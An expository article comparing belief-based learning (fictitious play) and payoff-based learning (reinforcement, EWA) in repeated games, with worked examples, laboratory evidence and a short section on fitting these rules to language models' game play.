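# Belief-based and payoff-based learning in games: when action values match a belief about the opponent

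## Background: repeated games, mixed strategies and action values

The theory of learning in games studies how players who meet repeatedly choose their actions, and whether those choices eventually settle. In many of its models, each player keeps a running estimate of the value of each available action. A belief learner tallies the opponent's moves, treats the tally as a forecast, and calculates what each of its own actions would earn against that forecast. A payoff learner keeps a running average of the payoffs from each of its own actions and uses no information about the opponent. The two learners can reach different estimates, even in the same game against the same opponent. Explaining exactly when the estimates differ, and when the difference disappears, requires a little game theory.

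### Games in matrix form

In the simplest kind of two-player game, each player has a finite list of actions, both choose at the same time, and each pair of actions gives each player a payoff. One player's payoffs form a matrix $R$, with that player's actions in the rows and the opponent's in the columns, so $R(a,b)$ is what the player receives from action $a$ when the opponent plays $b$. The opponent's payoff matrix follows the same convention, with the opponent's own actions in the rows.

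In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

Rock-paper-scissors, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Examples of Games*, present as a generalised matching pennies, has three actions. Player 1's payoffs are:

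| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both games are zero-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs add up to zero for every pair of actions. At the opposite extreme are identical-interest games (also called partnership games), where both players always receive the same payoff and the only difficulty is coordination. Most games fall between these extremes, but learning rules have the best-established guarantees in these two classes.

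In repeated play, the players face the same payoff matrices every round, and only what they remember carries over between rounds. The learners in this literature are usually myopic, meaning that they try to do well in the current round and ignore how their move might change the opponent's later behaviour.

### Mixed strategies, beliefs and action values

A player of matching pennies who always shows heads will soon lose to an attentive opponent, so players need to be able to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions (Nash, 1951, *Non-Cooperative Games*). The two players draw their actions independently.

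A belief is a distribution $p$ over the opponent's actions. It has the same mathematical form as a mixed strategy, but the player uses it as a forecast. In fictitious play, the oldest learning rule of this type, the belief is the frequency of the opponent's past moves. A belief can be wrong, and in fictitious play it generally rests on a false premise, because the player assumes the opponent's strategy is fixed when the opponent is also learning.

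Given a belief, each action has an expected payoff. If the player chooses $a$, the opponent answers with $b$ with probability $p(b)$, and the player then receives $R(a,b)$. Weighting each possible payoff by its probability gives the action value

$$q(a) = \sum_b R(a,b)\,p(b).$$

This is the row-by-row rule for multiplying a matrix by a vector, so the list of action values is $q = Rp$.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors believes that the opponent plays rock half the time, paper three times in ten and scissors twice in ten. Then

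$$q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.3\\0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.1\\0.3\\-0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Paper has the highest value because it beats rock half the time and loses to scissors only a fifth of the time. In matching pennies, if player 1 believes that player 2 will play heads with probability $x$, then heads is worth $x-(1-x) = 2x-1$ to player 1 and tails is worth $1-2x$.

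The expected payoff of a mixed strategy $\pi$ is $\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)$, a weighted average of the action values. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so randomising never does better than playing the best single action. It does equally well only when all the actions that $\pi$ plays with positive probability are tied for best.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response to a belief is any strategy that maximises the expected payoff under that belief. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by doing so.

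Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. He also showed that a strategy pair is an equilibrium exactly when every action that either player uses with positive probability has the highest value available to that player. In matching pennies, no pair of pure actions meets this condition, because the losing player would do better by switching. For player 1 to randomise, heads and tails must have the same value, so $2x-1 = 1-2x$ and player 2 must play heads half the time. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that player 1 must also play heads half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is also uniform, with probability one third on each action, and in both games every action value is zero at equilibrium.

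An identical-interest game can have an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another equilibrium. In one of Nash's examples, both players receive 1 if each picks their first action and 0 otherwise. Both picking the first action is an equilibrium, and so is both picking the second, because a player who deviates alone still gets 0. Nash called the second equilibrium an example of instability.

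Players may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021), a review of learning rules for games, describes a classroom game in which each student names a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. In experiments the average is around 30, so the target is about 20, and a student who reasons all the way down to 0 loses. When the group plays repeatedly and sees the numbers chosen, the guesses move towards 0 without anyone having to reason that far.

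Repeated play can therefore lead players to an equilibrium where introspection does not, but it doesn't always. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, point out that the process Nash used in his existence proof fails to converge to an equilibrium. They show that this failure is one case of an impossibility result covering any dynamics that meet a minimal set of requirements. Convergence proofs therefore concern particular classes of games, usually zero-sum and identical-interest games.

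### Smoothed best responses

*Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (Leslie and Collins, 2002) gives two reasons why exact best responses are awkward for a learner, even in a game as small as matching pennies. First, all the actions in use at a mixed equilibrium have equal value, so a player who looks only at action values has no reason to keep the equilibrium probabilities; playing heads 90 per cent of the time would look just as good as playing it 50 per cent of the time. Second, taking a maximum is discontinuous. A learner whose estimates are 0.01 for heads and −0.01 for tails must play heads with certainty, even though the gap could easily be sampling noise. If the next few rounds reverse the gap, the learner switches to tails with certainty. Noisy estimates will hardly ever tie exactly, so exact maximisation will hardly ever produce a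 mixed strategy.

The standard repair is to reward randomness slightly. Instead of maximising expected payoff alone, the player chooses the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) + \tau H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when one action is certain and has its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ actions are equally likely. The temperature $\tau > 0$ sets the rate at which the player gives up expected payoff for randomness. The maximising distribution is the smoothed best response.

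It has an explicit formula. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must leave the objective unchanged, so the derivative $q(a) - \tau\log\pi(a) - \tau$ has to be the same for every action. Hence $\log\pi(a)$ equals $q(a)/\tau$ plus a constant, and since the probabilities must sum to one,

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(q(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(q(a')/\tau)}.$$

This is the softmax function. The maximiser is unique because entropy is strictly concave, and every action has positive probability because an exponential is never zero. Leslie and Collins allow other smoothing terms in place of entropy, provided they are smooth and strictly concave and their slope becomes infinite as the distribution nears the edge of the set of strategies. Under these conditions, the maximiser is still unique and still gives every action positive probability. Entropy is the common choice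 and gives a simple formula.

Softmax probabilities can also result from errors in judging action values. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, note that if independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) is added to each action value, and the player picks the action that then looks best, the choice frequencies are exactly softmax. An observer could therefore interpret softmax play as deliberate exploration or as imperfect judgement, since the mathematics is the same for both.

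Suppose player 1 in matching pennies believes that the opponent plays heads with probability 3/4. Heads is then worth 0.5 and tails −0.5. With two actions, softmax uses the values only through their difference, which is 1 here, so player 1 plays heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\tau})$.

| Temperature | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| $\tau = 0.25$ | 0.982 | 0.018 |

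The exact best response would be heads with probability one, and the smoothed response approaches it as the temperature falls towards zero. As the temperature rises without limit, the response approaches a fair coin toss whatever the values are. Low temperatures have a price for anyone who learns by trying things. In matching pennies the gap between the two values can be as large as 2, and at that gap the worse action still gets about 12 per cent of the play at $\tau = 1$ but only about 0.03 per cent at $\tau = 0.25$. (Some of the literature uses the inverse, $\lambda = 1/\tau$, under the name of precision, so high precision means low temperature.)

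Adding the same constant to every action value leaves softmax choice unchanged. If each $q(a)$ becomes $q(a)+c$, every exponential is multiplied by $e^{c/\tau}$, which cancels between the numerator and denominator. Values of 10.5 and 9.5 therefore give the same play as 0.5 and −0.5. A softmax player that overrates all its actions by the same amount plays as it would with correct values, so nobody could detect the mistake from its moves. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, contrast softmax with an older rule that chooses each action with probability proportional to its payoff. Under that rule, payoffs of 2 and 1 give the better action a probability of 2/3, but adding 10 to both lowers it to 12/23. Multiplying every value by four, however, changes softmax play in the same way as dividing the temperature by four, so a temperature is meaningful only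 relative to the size of the payoffs.

### The Nash distribution

If players use smoothed best responses, the natural resting point is a pair of strategies in which each is the smoothed best response to the other. Writing $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two payoff matrices, the condition is

$$\pi_1 = \text{softmax}(R_1\pi_2/\tau), \qquad \pi_2 = \text{softmax}(R_2\pi_1/\tau).$$

Leslie and Collins call such a pair a Nash distribution. Economists call it a quantal response equilibrium, a name from McKelvey and Palfrey's *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995), which introduced the idea and proved that such a point exists. It is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium of an altered game in which each player's payoff includes the entropy bonus. Two-player zero-sum games have only one for each temperature. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023)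 notes this for a broader class of games that includes them.

In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the Nash distribution is uniform at every temperature, because all actions have equal value against a uniform opponent and the softmax of equal values is uniform. The two games are convenient but slightly misleading examples, because smoothing generally moves the equilibrium. Consider matching pennies with player 1's reward for matching on heads raised from 1 to 7 and the other rewards unchanged. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 still shows heads half the time, but player 2 shows heads only 20 per cent of the time, which keeps player 1 indifferent. In the Nash distribution at $\tau = 1$, player 1 shows heads about 72 per cent of the time and player 2 about 29 per cent. At $\tau = 0.1$, the figures are about 53 and 20 per cent, close to the exact equilibrium.

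At a Nash distribution, a player's expected payoff is at most $\tau\log n$ below that of a best response, where $n$ is the number of actions. The smoothed response maximises expected payoff plus $\tau$ times the entropy $H(\pi)$, so this sum is at least as large as the payoff of the best single action, which has zero entropy. The loss in expected payoff is therefore at most $\tau H(\pi)$, and $H(\pi)$ is at most $\log n$. With two actions and $\tau = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.07. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) uses a bound of this kind to show that low-temperature quantal response equilibria are approximate Nash equilibria.

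The converse is false, because some Nash equilibria have no Nash distribution near them. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, for softmax choice, the limits as the noise goes to zero form only a subset of the Nash equilibria. Nash's unstable example shows how an equilibrium can be left out. The second action is always worth 0, and the first is worth the probability that the other player picks their first action. The first action is therefore never worth less than the second, so each player picks it at least half the time, which makes it worth at least a half to the other player. At $\tau = 0.1$, both players then pick the first action more than 99 per cent of the time, so there is no Nash distribution near the equilibrium where both pick the second.

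Leslie and Collins show in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* that learners that work from action values cannot in general play at a Nash equilibrium, but can reach a Nash distribution if they use smoothed best responses.

### What a player needs to know

The payoff matrix and the belief enter the softmax formula only through $q$, so a player who had the right action values could compute its smoothed best response without knowing the rules of the game or anything about the opponent. Leslie and Collins started their 2002 work from the observation that the only reason players need to know the game and watch each other is to estimate what their own actions are worth.

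Payoffs carry some information about the opponent's strategy. Each round, the player receives one entry of the matrix, $R(a,b)$, from the row of the action it chose and the column of a move it did not see. It cannot count the opponent's moves, and may not know what moves the opponent has or even that there is an opponent. But its action values depend on the opponent's strategy, so, as *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) observes, the player can use estimates of those values to infer the strategy without observing the moves directly. If the opponent's strategy never changed, the average payoff from each action would approach its expected payoff. In a game, however, the opponent is learning too, and its strategy changes while the player is still forming these averages. Each action's average then depends on what the opponent was doing in the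 rounds when the player chose that action. Can a player who never sees the opponent's moves still end up with the action values of one who tracks them?

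## Two ways to learn what an action is worth

Whether action values match a belief about the opponent depends on how each player revises its estimates after a round. A belief learner revises its forecast of what the opponent will do, while a payoff learner revises its estimate of the value of the action it just took. The formulas for these two revisions are more similar than the descriptions suggest.

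### Fictitious play and its smoothed form

In fictitious play, the player keeps a tally of the opponent's actions and plays a best response to it. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) describes the tally as a list of weights, one for each of the opponent's actions. The starting weights express any hunch the player has before the first round. Whenever the opponent plays an action, the player adds 1 to that action's weight. The probability the player assigns to each action is its share of the total weight.

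If the starting weights add up to $W$ and the opponent plays $b_t$ in round $t$, the belief changes according to

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + \frac{1}{W+t}\,\bigl(e_{b_t} - p_{t-1}\bigr),$$

where $e_{b_t}$ is the distribution that puts probability one on $b_t$. Each round, the belief takes a step towards the move the player has just seen. The steps shrink because one more observation matters less to a player who already has many. A player who thinks that old observations go out of date can use a constant step $\alpha$ instead, so that each observation loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its influence every round. This variant is weighted fictitious play.

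A Bayesian would compute the same tally if they assumed that the opponent draws every move independently from one fixed mixed strategy and had a Dirichlet prior over that strategy. Fudenberg and Levine think a fixed strategy is a reasonable first hypothesis in many situations, but they don't expect players to keep it when it obviously fails.

Fictitious play fails badly in an example from earlier work by Fudenberg and Kreps. Two players each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Both start with weight 1 on the other player's action A and weight $\sqrt{2}$ on B. Each expects B, so both play A. The weight on A is now 2, so each expects A and both play B, and they keep alternating together forever. Each player's belief that the other will play A approaches one half, which makes each action seem worth about one half, yet both players earn 0 in every round.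 The players never correct the mistake because fictitious play ignores the payoffs they have received. They count how often the opponent played A, but don't track that it happened in exactly the rounds when they played A too. A player who averaged its own payoffs would have valued both actions at 0.

Smoothed fictitious play, also called stochastic fictitious play, keeps the tally but replaces the best response with the smoothed best response. Its random choices break up the lockstep. Fudenberg and Levine also report that the smoothed rule is guaranteed, in the long run, to earn at least as much as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's overall frequencies, apart from a small loss due to the smoothing. Exact fictitious play has no such guarantee. In the example, either player would have earned one half per round by never changing its action against the same sequence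 of moves.

### The plain payoff rule

A payoff learner keeps no tally. It chooses an action $a_t$, receives a payoff $r_t$, and moves the value of that action part of the way towards the payoff:

$$q_t(a_t) = q_{t-1}(a_t) + \alpha\,\bigl(r_t - q_{t-1}(a_t)\bigr).$$

The values of the player's other actions do not change. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses this rule as a simplified form of Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning (machine learning from rewards). If $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of times the player has chosen $a$, then $q(a)$ is the average payoff from $a$ so far. A constant $\alpha$ gives more weight to recent payoffs.

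When a single player learns in an unchanging environment, the values converge to the true expected payoffs if the player tries every action infinitely often and reduces the step size slowly enough. Claus and Boutilier point out that this guarantee no longer holds when several players learn at once.

The rule does not specify how the player turns values into choices. If a payoff learner and a smoothed belief learner both use softmax at the same temperature, any difference in their play must come from a difference in their action values.

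### Updating a belief updates every action's value

To compare the two rules, take the belief update with step $\alpha$ and multiply both sides by the player's payoff matrix $R$. Since $q = Rp$, the beliefs become action values. The product $Re_{b_t}$ is the column of the matrix for the opponent's move $b_t$, which lists what each of the player's actions earns against that move. Row by row, the result is

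$$q_t(a) = q_{t-1}(a) + \alpha\,\bigl(R(a,b_t) - q_{t-1}(a)\bigr) \qquad \text{for every action } a.$$

For the action the player chose, $R(a,b_t)$ is the payoff the player received, and the formula is the plain payoff rule. For every other action, $R(a,b_t)$ is the payoff the action would have earned against the same move, which economists call a forgone payoff.

A belief learner could therefore discard its belief, keep only the list of values, and play exactly as before, provided that its first values come from some belief and it uses the same step for every action. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, a 2017 paper on learning rules, also links the two families of learners through how a player updates the values of actions it did not play.

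One round of matching pennies shows the difference. Player 1 thinks the opponent is equally likely to play heads or tails, so both of player 1's actions are worth 0. Player 1 learns with a step size of 0.1. Player 1 plays tails, the opponent plays heads, and player 1 loses 1.

| | Belief that the opponent plays heads | Value of heads | Value of tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the round** | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
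| **Belief learner, after** | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Payoff learner, after** | (keeps none) | 0 | −0.10 |

The belief learner raises its probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.55, which makes heads worth $2 \times 0.55 - 1 = 0.10$ and tails worth −0.10. Updating both values directly from payoffs gives the same result. Tails earned −1, so its value moves a tenth of the way from 0 to −1, and heads would have earned 1, so its value moves a tenth of the way from 0 to 1. The payoff learner updates only tails, so its value for heads stays at 0. With softmax at a temperature of 0.25, the belief learner now plays heads with probability 0.69 and the payoff learner with probability 0.60.

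If player 1 had played heads in that round, the belief learner would have ended with the same values, but the payoff learner would have valued heads at 0.10 and tails at 0. A payoff learner's values depend on its own choices as well as the opponent's. If player 1 chooses by tossing a fair coin, the payoff learner's values move on average to 0.05 for heads and −0.05 for tails, half as far as the belief learner's, because it updates each action only half the time.

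A payoff learner that plays its actions with unequal probabilities also updates their values at unequal rates. If it plays heads 98 per cent of the time, it updates heads 49 times as often as tails, so its estimate for tails can lag far behind the opponent's current behaviour. Leslie and Collins's individual Q-learning rule corrects the imbalance by dividing each step by the probability of the action taken.

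### What each learner needs to see and know

To work out a forgone payoff, a belief learner has to know its own payoff function and see the opponent's action. It does not have to see the payoff it received, which it can look up in the payoff matrix. A player who is shown the forgone payoffs directly needs to know neither the payoff function nor the opponent's action. For example, an investor who holds one stock can read the returns on all the others in a newspaper and update every value without knowing who else traded.

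Claus and Boutilier studied a learner that falls between the belief learner and the payoff learner. A joint-action learner sees the opponent's actions but starts without knowing its own payoff function. It applies the plain payoff rule to each pair of actions, which gradually gives it an estimate $Q(a,b)$ of every entry in its payoff matrix. It also tallies the opponent's moves, as in fictitious play, and combines the two:

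$$q(a) = \sum_b Q(a,b)\,p(b).$$

This is the belief learner's formula with an estimated matrix in place of the true one. If payoffs contain no randomness, the player could in principle fill in each entry after a single visit, and once every entry was filled it would be an ordinary belief learner. With ten actions on each side, a joint-action learner keeps 100 values plus the tally, while a payoff learner keeps 10 values.

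| Learner | Own payoff | Own payoff function | Opponent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief learner** | need not see | must know | must see |
| **Joint-action learner** | must see | learns it | must see |
| **Player shown every forgone payoff** | must see, for all actions | need not know | need not see |
| **Payoff learner** | must see, for the chosen action | need not know | need not see |

Ozdaglar and colleagues divide learning problems along similar lines. In their model-based setting, players have what a belief learner needs; in the model-free setting, they have what a joint-action learner needs; and in the minimal-information setting, they have only what a payoff learner needs. (Learners who see the moves of some opponents but not others come up with games of more than two players.)

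The joint-action learner's extra information helped only a little in Claus and Boutilier's experiments. Two players, each with two actions, earned 10 if they coordinated and 0 if they did not, and both used softmax with a falling temperature. Over 100 trials, pairs of payoff learners coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two equilibria in about half the trials, and pairs of joint-action learners did somewhat better. Claus and Boutilier attribute the small difference to both kinds of learner feeding roughly the same numbers into softmax. The joint-action learner calculates an expected payoff from its matrix and its belief, and the payoff learner gets a similar number by averaging the payoffs it receives.

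The point is clearer in a harder game, where each player has three actions. If both choose their first action, or both their third, they each get 10. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they each receive a penalty. If both choose the second, they get a small reward, and every other combination gives 0. If the penalty is 100 and the partner is still choosing at random, the first action is worth $(10 + 0 - 100)/3 = -30$, and so is the third. A payoff learner discovers this through its losses, while a joint-action learner calculates it from its belief. Both kinds of learner then switch to the second action, and once both partners have done so, neither has a reason to leave. Seeing the partner's moves does not prevent this, because the values were correct for the partner's behaviour at the time.

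### Experience-weighted attraction

Since belief learning and payoff learning differ in their treatment of forgone payoffs, it is natural to give those payoffs an adjustable weight. Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, did so in a rule that economists usually shorten to EWA. The player keeps a score $A(a)$ for each action, its attraction, and a running measure $N$ of how much experience it has. In the notation of a later account, Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, the updates are

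$$N_t = \phi(1-\kappa)N_{t-1} + 1, \qquad A_t(a) = \frac{\phi N_{t-1}A_{t-1}(a) + w_t(a)\,R(a,b_t)}{N_t}.$$

The weight $w_t(a)$ is 1 for the action the player chose and $\delta$ for every other action. Softmax then turns the attractions into choice probabilities.

Camerer and colleagues read $\delta$ as the strength of the player's imagination or regret, or as the reliability of its information about forgone payoffs. The parameter $\phi$ sets how much of the past the player retains. A low value can mean that the player forgets, or that it deliberately discards old information because the opponent is changing. The parameter $\kappa$ determines whether attractions are averages ($\kappa = 0$) or running totals ($\kappa = 1$). Totals can grow much larger than averages, and since softmax depends on differences, a player who keeps totals can lock in to a favourite action sooner.

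| Kind of learner | $\delta$ | $\kappa$ | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious play** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted fictitious play** | 1 | 0 | between 0 and 1 |
| **Response to the last move only** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Averaging reinforcement** | 0 | 0 | any |
| **Cumulative reinforcement** | 0 | 1 | any |

The first three rows follow from a short calculation. With $\kappa = 0$, the experience weight obeys $N_t = \phi N_{t-1} + 1$, so $\phi N_{t-1} = N_t - 1$. Substituting this, with $\delta = 1$, gives

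$$A_t(a) = A_{t-1}(a) + \frac{1}{N_t}\bigl(R(a,b_t) - A_{t-1}(a)\bigr)$$

for every action, which is the belief learner's update with step $1/N_t$. If $\phi = 1$, then $N_t$ grows by one each round and the steps shrink as in fictitious play. If $\phi = 0.9$, then $N_t$ settles at 10 and the step at 0.1, the value in the matching pennies example. If $\phi = 0$, the step is 1 and the player responds only to the opponent's last move. (These settings reproduce the beliefs. For exact best responses, the temperature must also go to zero.)

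The reinforcement rows are less exact, because no setting of EWA gives the plain payoff rule. EWA multiplies every old attraction by the same factor, including the attractions of actions the player did not choose, which the plain payoff rule leaves unchanged. With $\delta = 0$ and $\kappa = 0$, the attraction of an unplayed action drifts towards 0, as if the player had tried it and earned nothing. Because Camerer and colleagues also shift all payoffs to make the lowest possible payoff 0, the player in effect treats an unplayed action as having earned the worst payoff in the game.

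Adding 1 to every payoff in matching pennies makes a win pay 2 and a loss pay 0. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, both actions are then worth 1 on average. A plain payoff learner who plays heads 90 per cent of the time will in the long run value both at about 1. Averaging reinforcement gives heads an attraction of about 0.9 and tails about 0.1, because each attraction approaches the action's expected payoff multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose it. For a general $\delta$, the multiplier is $\delta + (1-\delta)\pi(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of playing $a$. An attraction settles at the action's expected payoff regardless of how often the player chooses it only when $\delta = 1$. At lower values of $\delta$, the attraction also depends on how often the player chooses the action, so adding a constant to every payoff can change the player's behaviour.

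Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, describe a case in which $\delta$, the weight on forgone payoffs, has no effect. The players meet many times between updates, so the frequency of each action matches its probability. A player who randomises then tries every action before each update. Because no action goes unplayed, Pangallo and colleagues set $\delta = 1$ in this limit. A payoff learner would also have fresh payoffs for all its actions at each update, all earned against the same opponent strategy.

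Camerer and colleagues also describe a version of EWA in which the parameters adjust themselves. The player compares the opponent's latest move with the history of their moves. If the opponent repeats one action nine times and then takes a new one, $\phi$ drops to 0.19, so the player discards most of what it had learned. (A smoothing step for the early rounds changes this figure slightly.) If the opponent becomes predictable, $\phi$ rises towards 1. In games with an equilibrium in pure actions, $\delta$ rises too, and the player ends up using fictitious play, provided that attractions are averages. The player can therefore start closer to a payoff learner and finish as a belief learner.

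### Laboratory studies of human players

Experimenters could use EWA to test which kind of learner people resemble by estimating $\delta$ from recorded choices. Camerer and Ho fitted it to three data sets and found values of $\delta$ generally around 0.5. This suggests that people respond about half as strongly to the payoffs they missed as to the payoffs they got. The pure payoff models often fitted the estimation data better than the belief models did, but predicted new data less well.

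Camerer and colleagues later ran a larger comparison on seven games. They estimated each model on 70 per cent of the subjects and used it to predict the choices of the other 30 per cent. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly. The belief model is weighted fictitious play, and the payoff model is a reinforcement rule that also accounts for how much payoffs vary.

| Game | Choices predicted | Random guessing | Belief model | Payoff model | EWA |
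|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continental divide** | 315 | 7 | 25 | 45 | 47 |
| **Median action** | 160 | 14 | 82 | 74 | 79 |
| **Beauty contest** | 580 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| **Price matching** | 160 | 0.8 | 36 | 41 | 43 |
| **Mixed equilibrium** | 960 | 21 | 34 | 33 | 36 |
| **Patent race** | 1,760 | 18 | 53 | 65 | 65 |
| **Market entry** | 739 | 50 | 66 | 70 | 70 |

In the continental divide game, groups of seven people each chose a number from 1 to 14, and each person's payoff depended on their own choice and the group's median. Everyone choosing 3 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 12, which pays about twice as much. All five groups that started with a median below 7 moved to the lower-paying equilibrium, while the five that started above 7 moved to the higher-paying one. The payoff model predicted 45 per cent of these choices and the belief model 25 per cent.

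The payoff model's main weakness shows in the beauty contest, a game of guessing a fraction of the average. Only the winner of a round earns anything, so most players receive no payoff to learn from, and the model learns much too slowly. This is hard to see from the percentages in the table, because players choose among 101 numbers and no model often predicts the exact choice. It is clear from the log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the choices people made. The belief model scores −2,051 and the payoff model −2,504, where numbers closer to zero are better.

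The two models nearly tie in the mixed-equilibrium games, which are the ones most like matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Over 960 choices, the belief model scored −1,405 and the payoff model −1,392, which means they gave the average choice a probability of 23.1 and 23.5 per cent. Quantal response equilibrium, which involves no learning, scored −1,400. The data from these games are therefore weak evidence about which rule people use.

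Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement-based vs. Belief-based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric-information Games*, found a related difficulty in games where one player knows something the other does not. Both kinds of model predicted qualitatively similar play, cycling around the Nash equilibrium.

*Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) gives a mathematical reason why the two kinds of learning are hard to tell apart. It compares smoothed fictitious play with reinforcement learning that includes some experimentation, and shows that the average motion of each is a slightly altered form of the replicator dynamics, in which an action becomes more common when it does better than the player's average. In many cases the two learners end up in the same place. The main difference an observer could identify is that smoothed fictitious play learns faster. Experimenters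 usually estimate the speed of learning from the same data, which makes the two even harder to distinguish.

In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) simulated players who followed known rules and tested whether four of the usual estimation methods could recover those rules from the data. All four had difficulty. In a follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon collected a different kind of data and found evidence that people change their decision rule as they play. If so, a single estimate of $\delta$ for a whole session averages over more than one way of learning.

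Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that fitting one set of parameters to people who differ from one another can also severely bias the comparison in favour of reinforcement. The update rules may explain why. Suppose some people simply prefer heads, others prefer tails, and nobody learns anything. Each person's past choices then predict their future choices. A payoff model can fit this pattern as if it were learning, because its values depend on the player's own past choices. The values in a belief model depend only on the opponent's moves, so it cannot fit the pattern in this way.

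Camerer and colleagues reply that EWA usually recovers a simpler rule when that rule produced the data. They cite Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, and, surprisingly, Salmon's 2001 paper. But they accept part of Wilcox's criticism, agreeing that differences between people may explain why low values of $\delta$ often fit well in games with mixed equilibria. That is a large concession, because those games supply many of the estimates that make people look like payoff learners. Fudenberg and Levine mention Salmon's and Wilcox's findings among their reasons for saying little about this literature in their survey.

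The evidence against particular learning models is stronger than the evidence for any one of them. Pure payoff-based learning poorly describes how people learn in games like the beauty contest, where they clearly learn from rounds that paid them nothing. Pure belief-based learning does badly in the continental divide and patent race games. It is still unclear which model better describes learning in matching pennies and similar games.

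### Language models as players

Researchers have started fitting the same learning rules to language models. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had humans and several language models from 2025 play 150 rounds of an inspection game. Each played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk. A computer algorithm played the employer, who chose whether to inspect, and adapted to the employee's choices. The prompt gave each language model the game's rules and the history of play, so every model had the information a belief learner needs.

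Sohail and colleagues fitted a payoff learner, fictitious play, and influence play, in which the player also accounts for how its own move will affect the opponent's next move. Influence play fitted the 67 human players and GPT-5 best. With an ordinary prompt, the payoff learner fitted DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best. When the prompt told the models to predict the employer's move before choosing, fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best and influence play fitted GPT-4.1 best.

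A further check casts doubt on the conclusion that DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 are payoff learners until they are asked to form a belief. Sohail and colleagues ran each winning rule forward on its own to see whether it reproduced the model's behaviour. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in 1.4 per cent of rounds, but the payoff learner fitted to it worked in 66 per cent. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 4.8 and 59 per cent. Both models shirked almost every time, and a rule that strengthens whatever the player has just done will predict such repetition well when it predicts one round at a time from the actual history, even if the player is not learning. With the prediction prompt, fictitious play came much closer to DeepSeek's behaviour. DeepSeek worked in 40 per cent of rounds and the fitted rule in 34 per cent, and both switched actions about 39 per cent of the time.

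DeepSeek's stated predictions in those games were no better than chance. This is compatible with fictitious play, because a belief learner acts on its forecast even when the forecast is poor, and this employer was built to outmanoeuvre a player who only counts the opponent's past actions.

Copies of one language model under one prompt behave much more alike than a group of people do, so the bias Wilcox found should be a smaller worry here. But this similarity also makes the results harder to check. Sohail and colleagues checked their human results by testing whether people with higher estimated parameters also behaved differently in the expected ways, and they did. The language models varied too little for the same check to mean much.

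They also had humans, GPT-5 and DeepSeek play rock-paper-scissors against algorithms of three levels of sophistication. The candidate rules included a payoff learner, which was not the best fit for any group. Fictitious play again fitted DeepSeek best when the prompt asked for a prediction. For humans, GPT-5, and DeepSeek with an ordinary prompt, the best-fitting rules all had the player reason about how deeply its opponent was reasoning, which neither a belief learner nor a payoff learner does.

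## What it means for action values to be belief-based

In the earlier round of matching pennies, the belief learner ended up valuing heads at 0.10 and tails at −0.10, while the payoff learner valued them at 0 and −0.10. The belief learner's values are correct against an opponent who plays heads 55 per cent of the time. No opponent would make the payoff learner's values correct, because if tails loses on average, heads must win on average.

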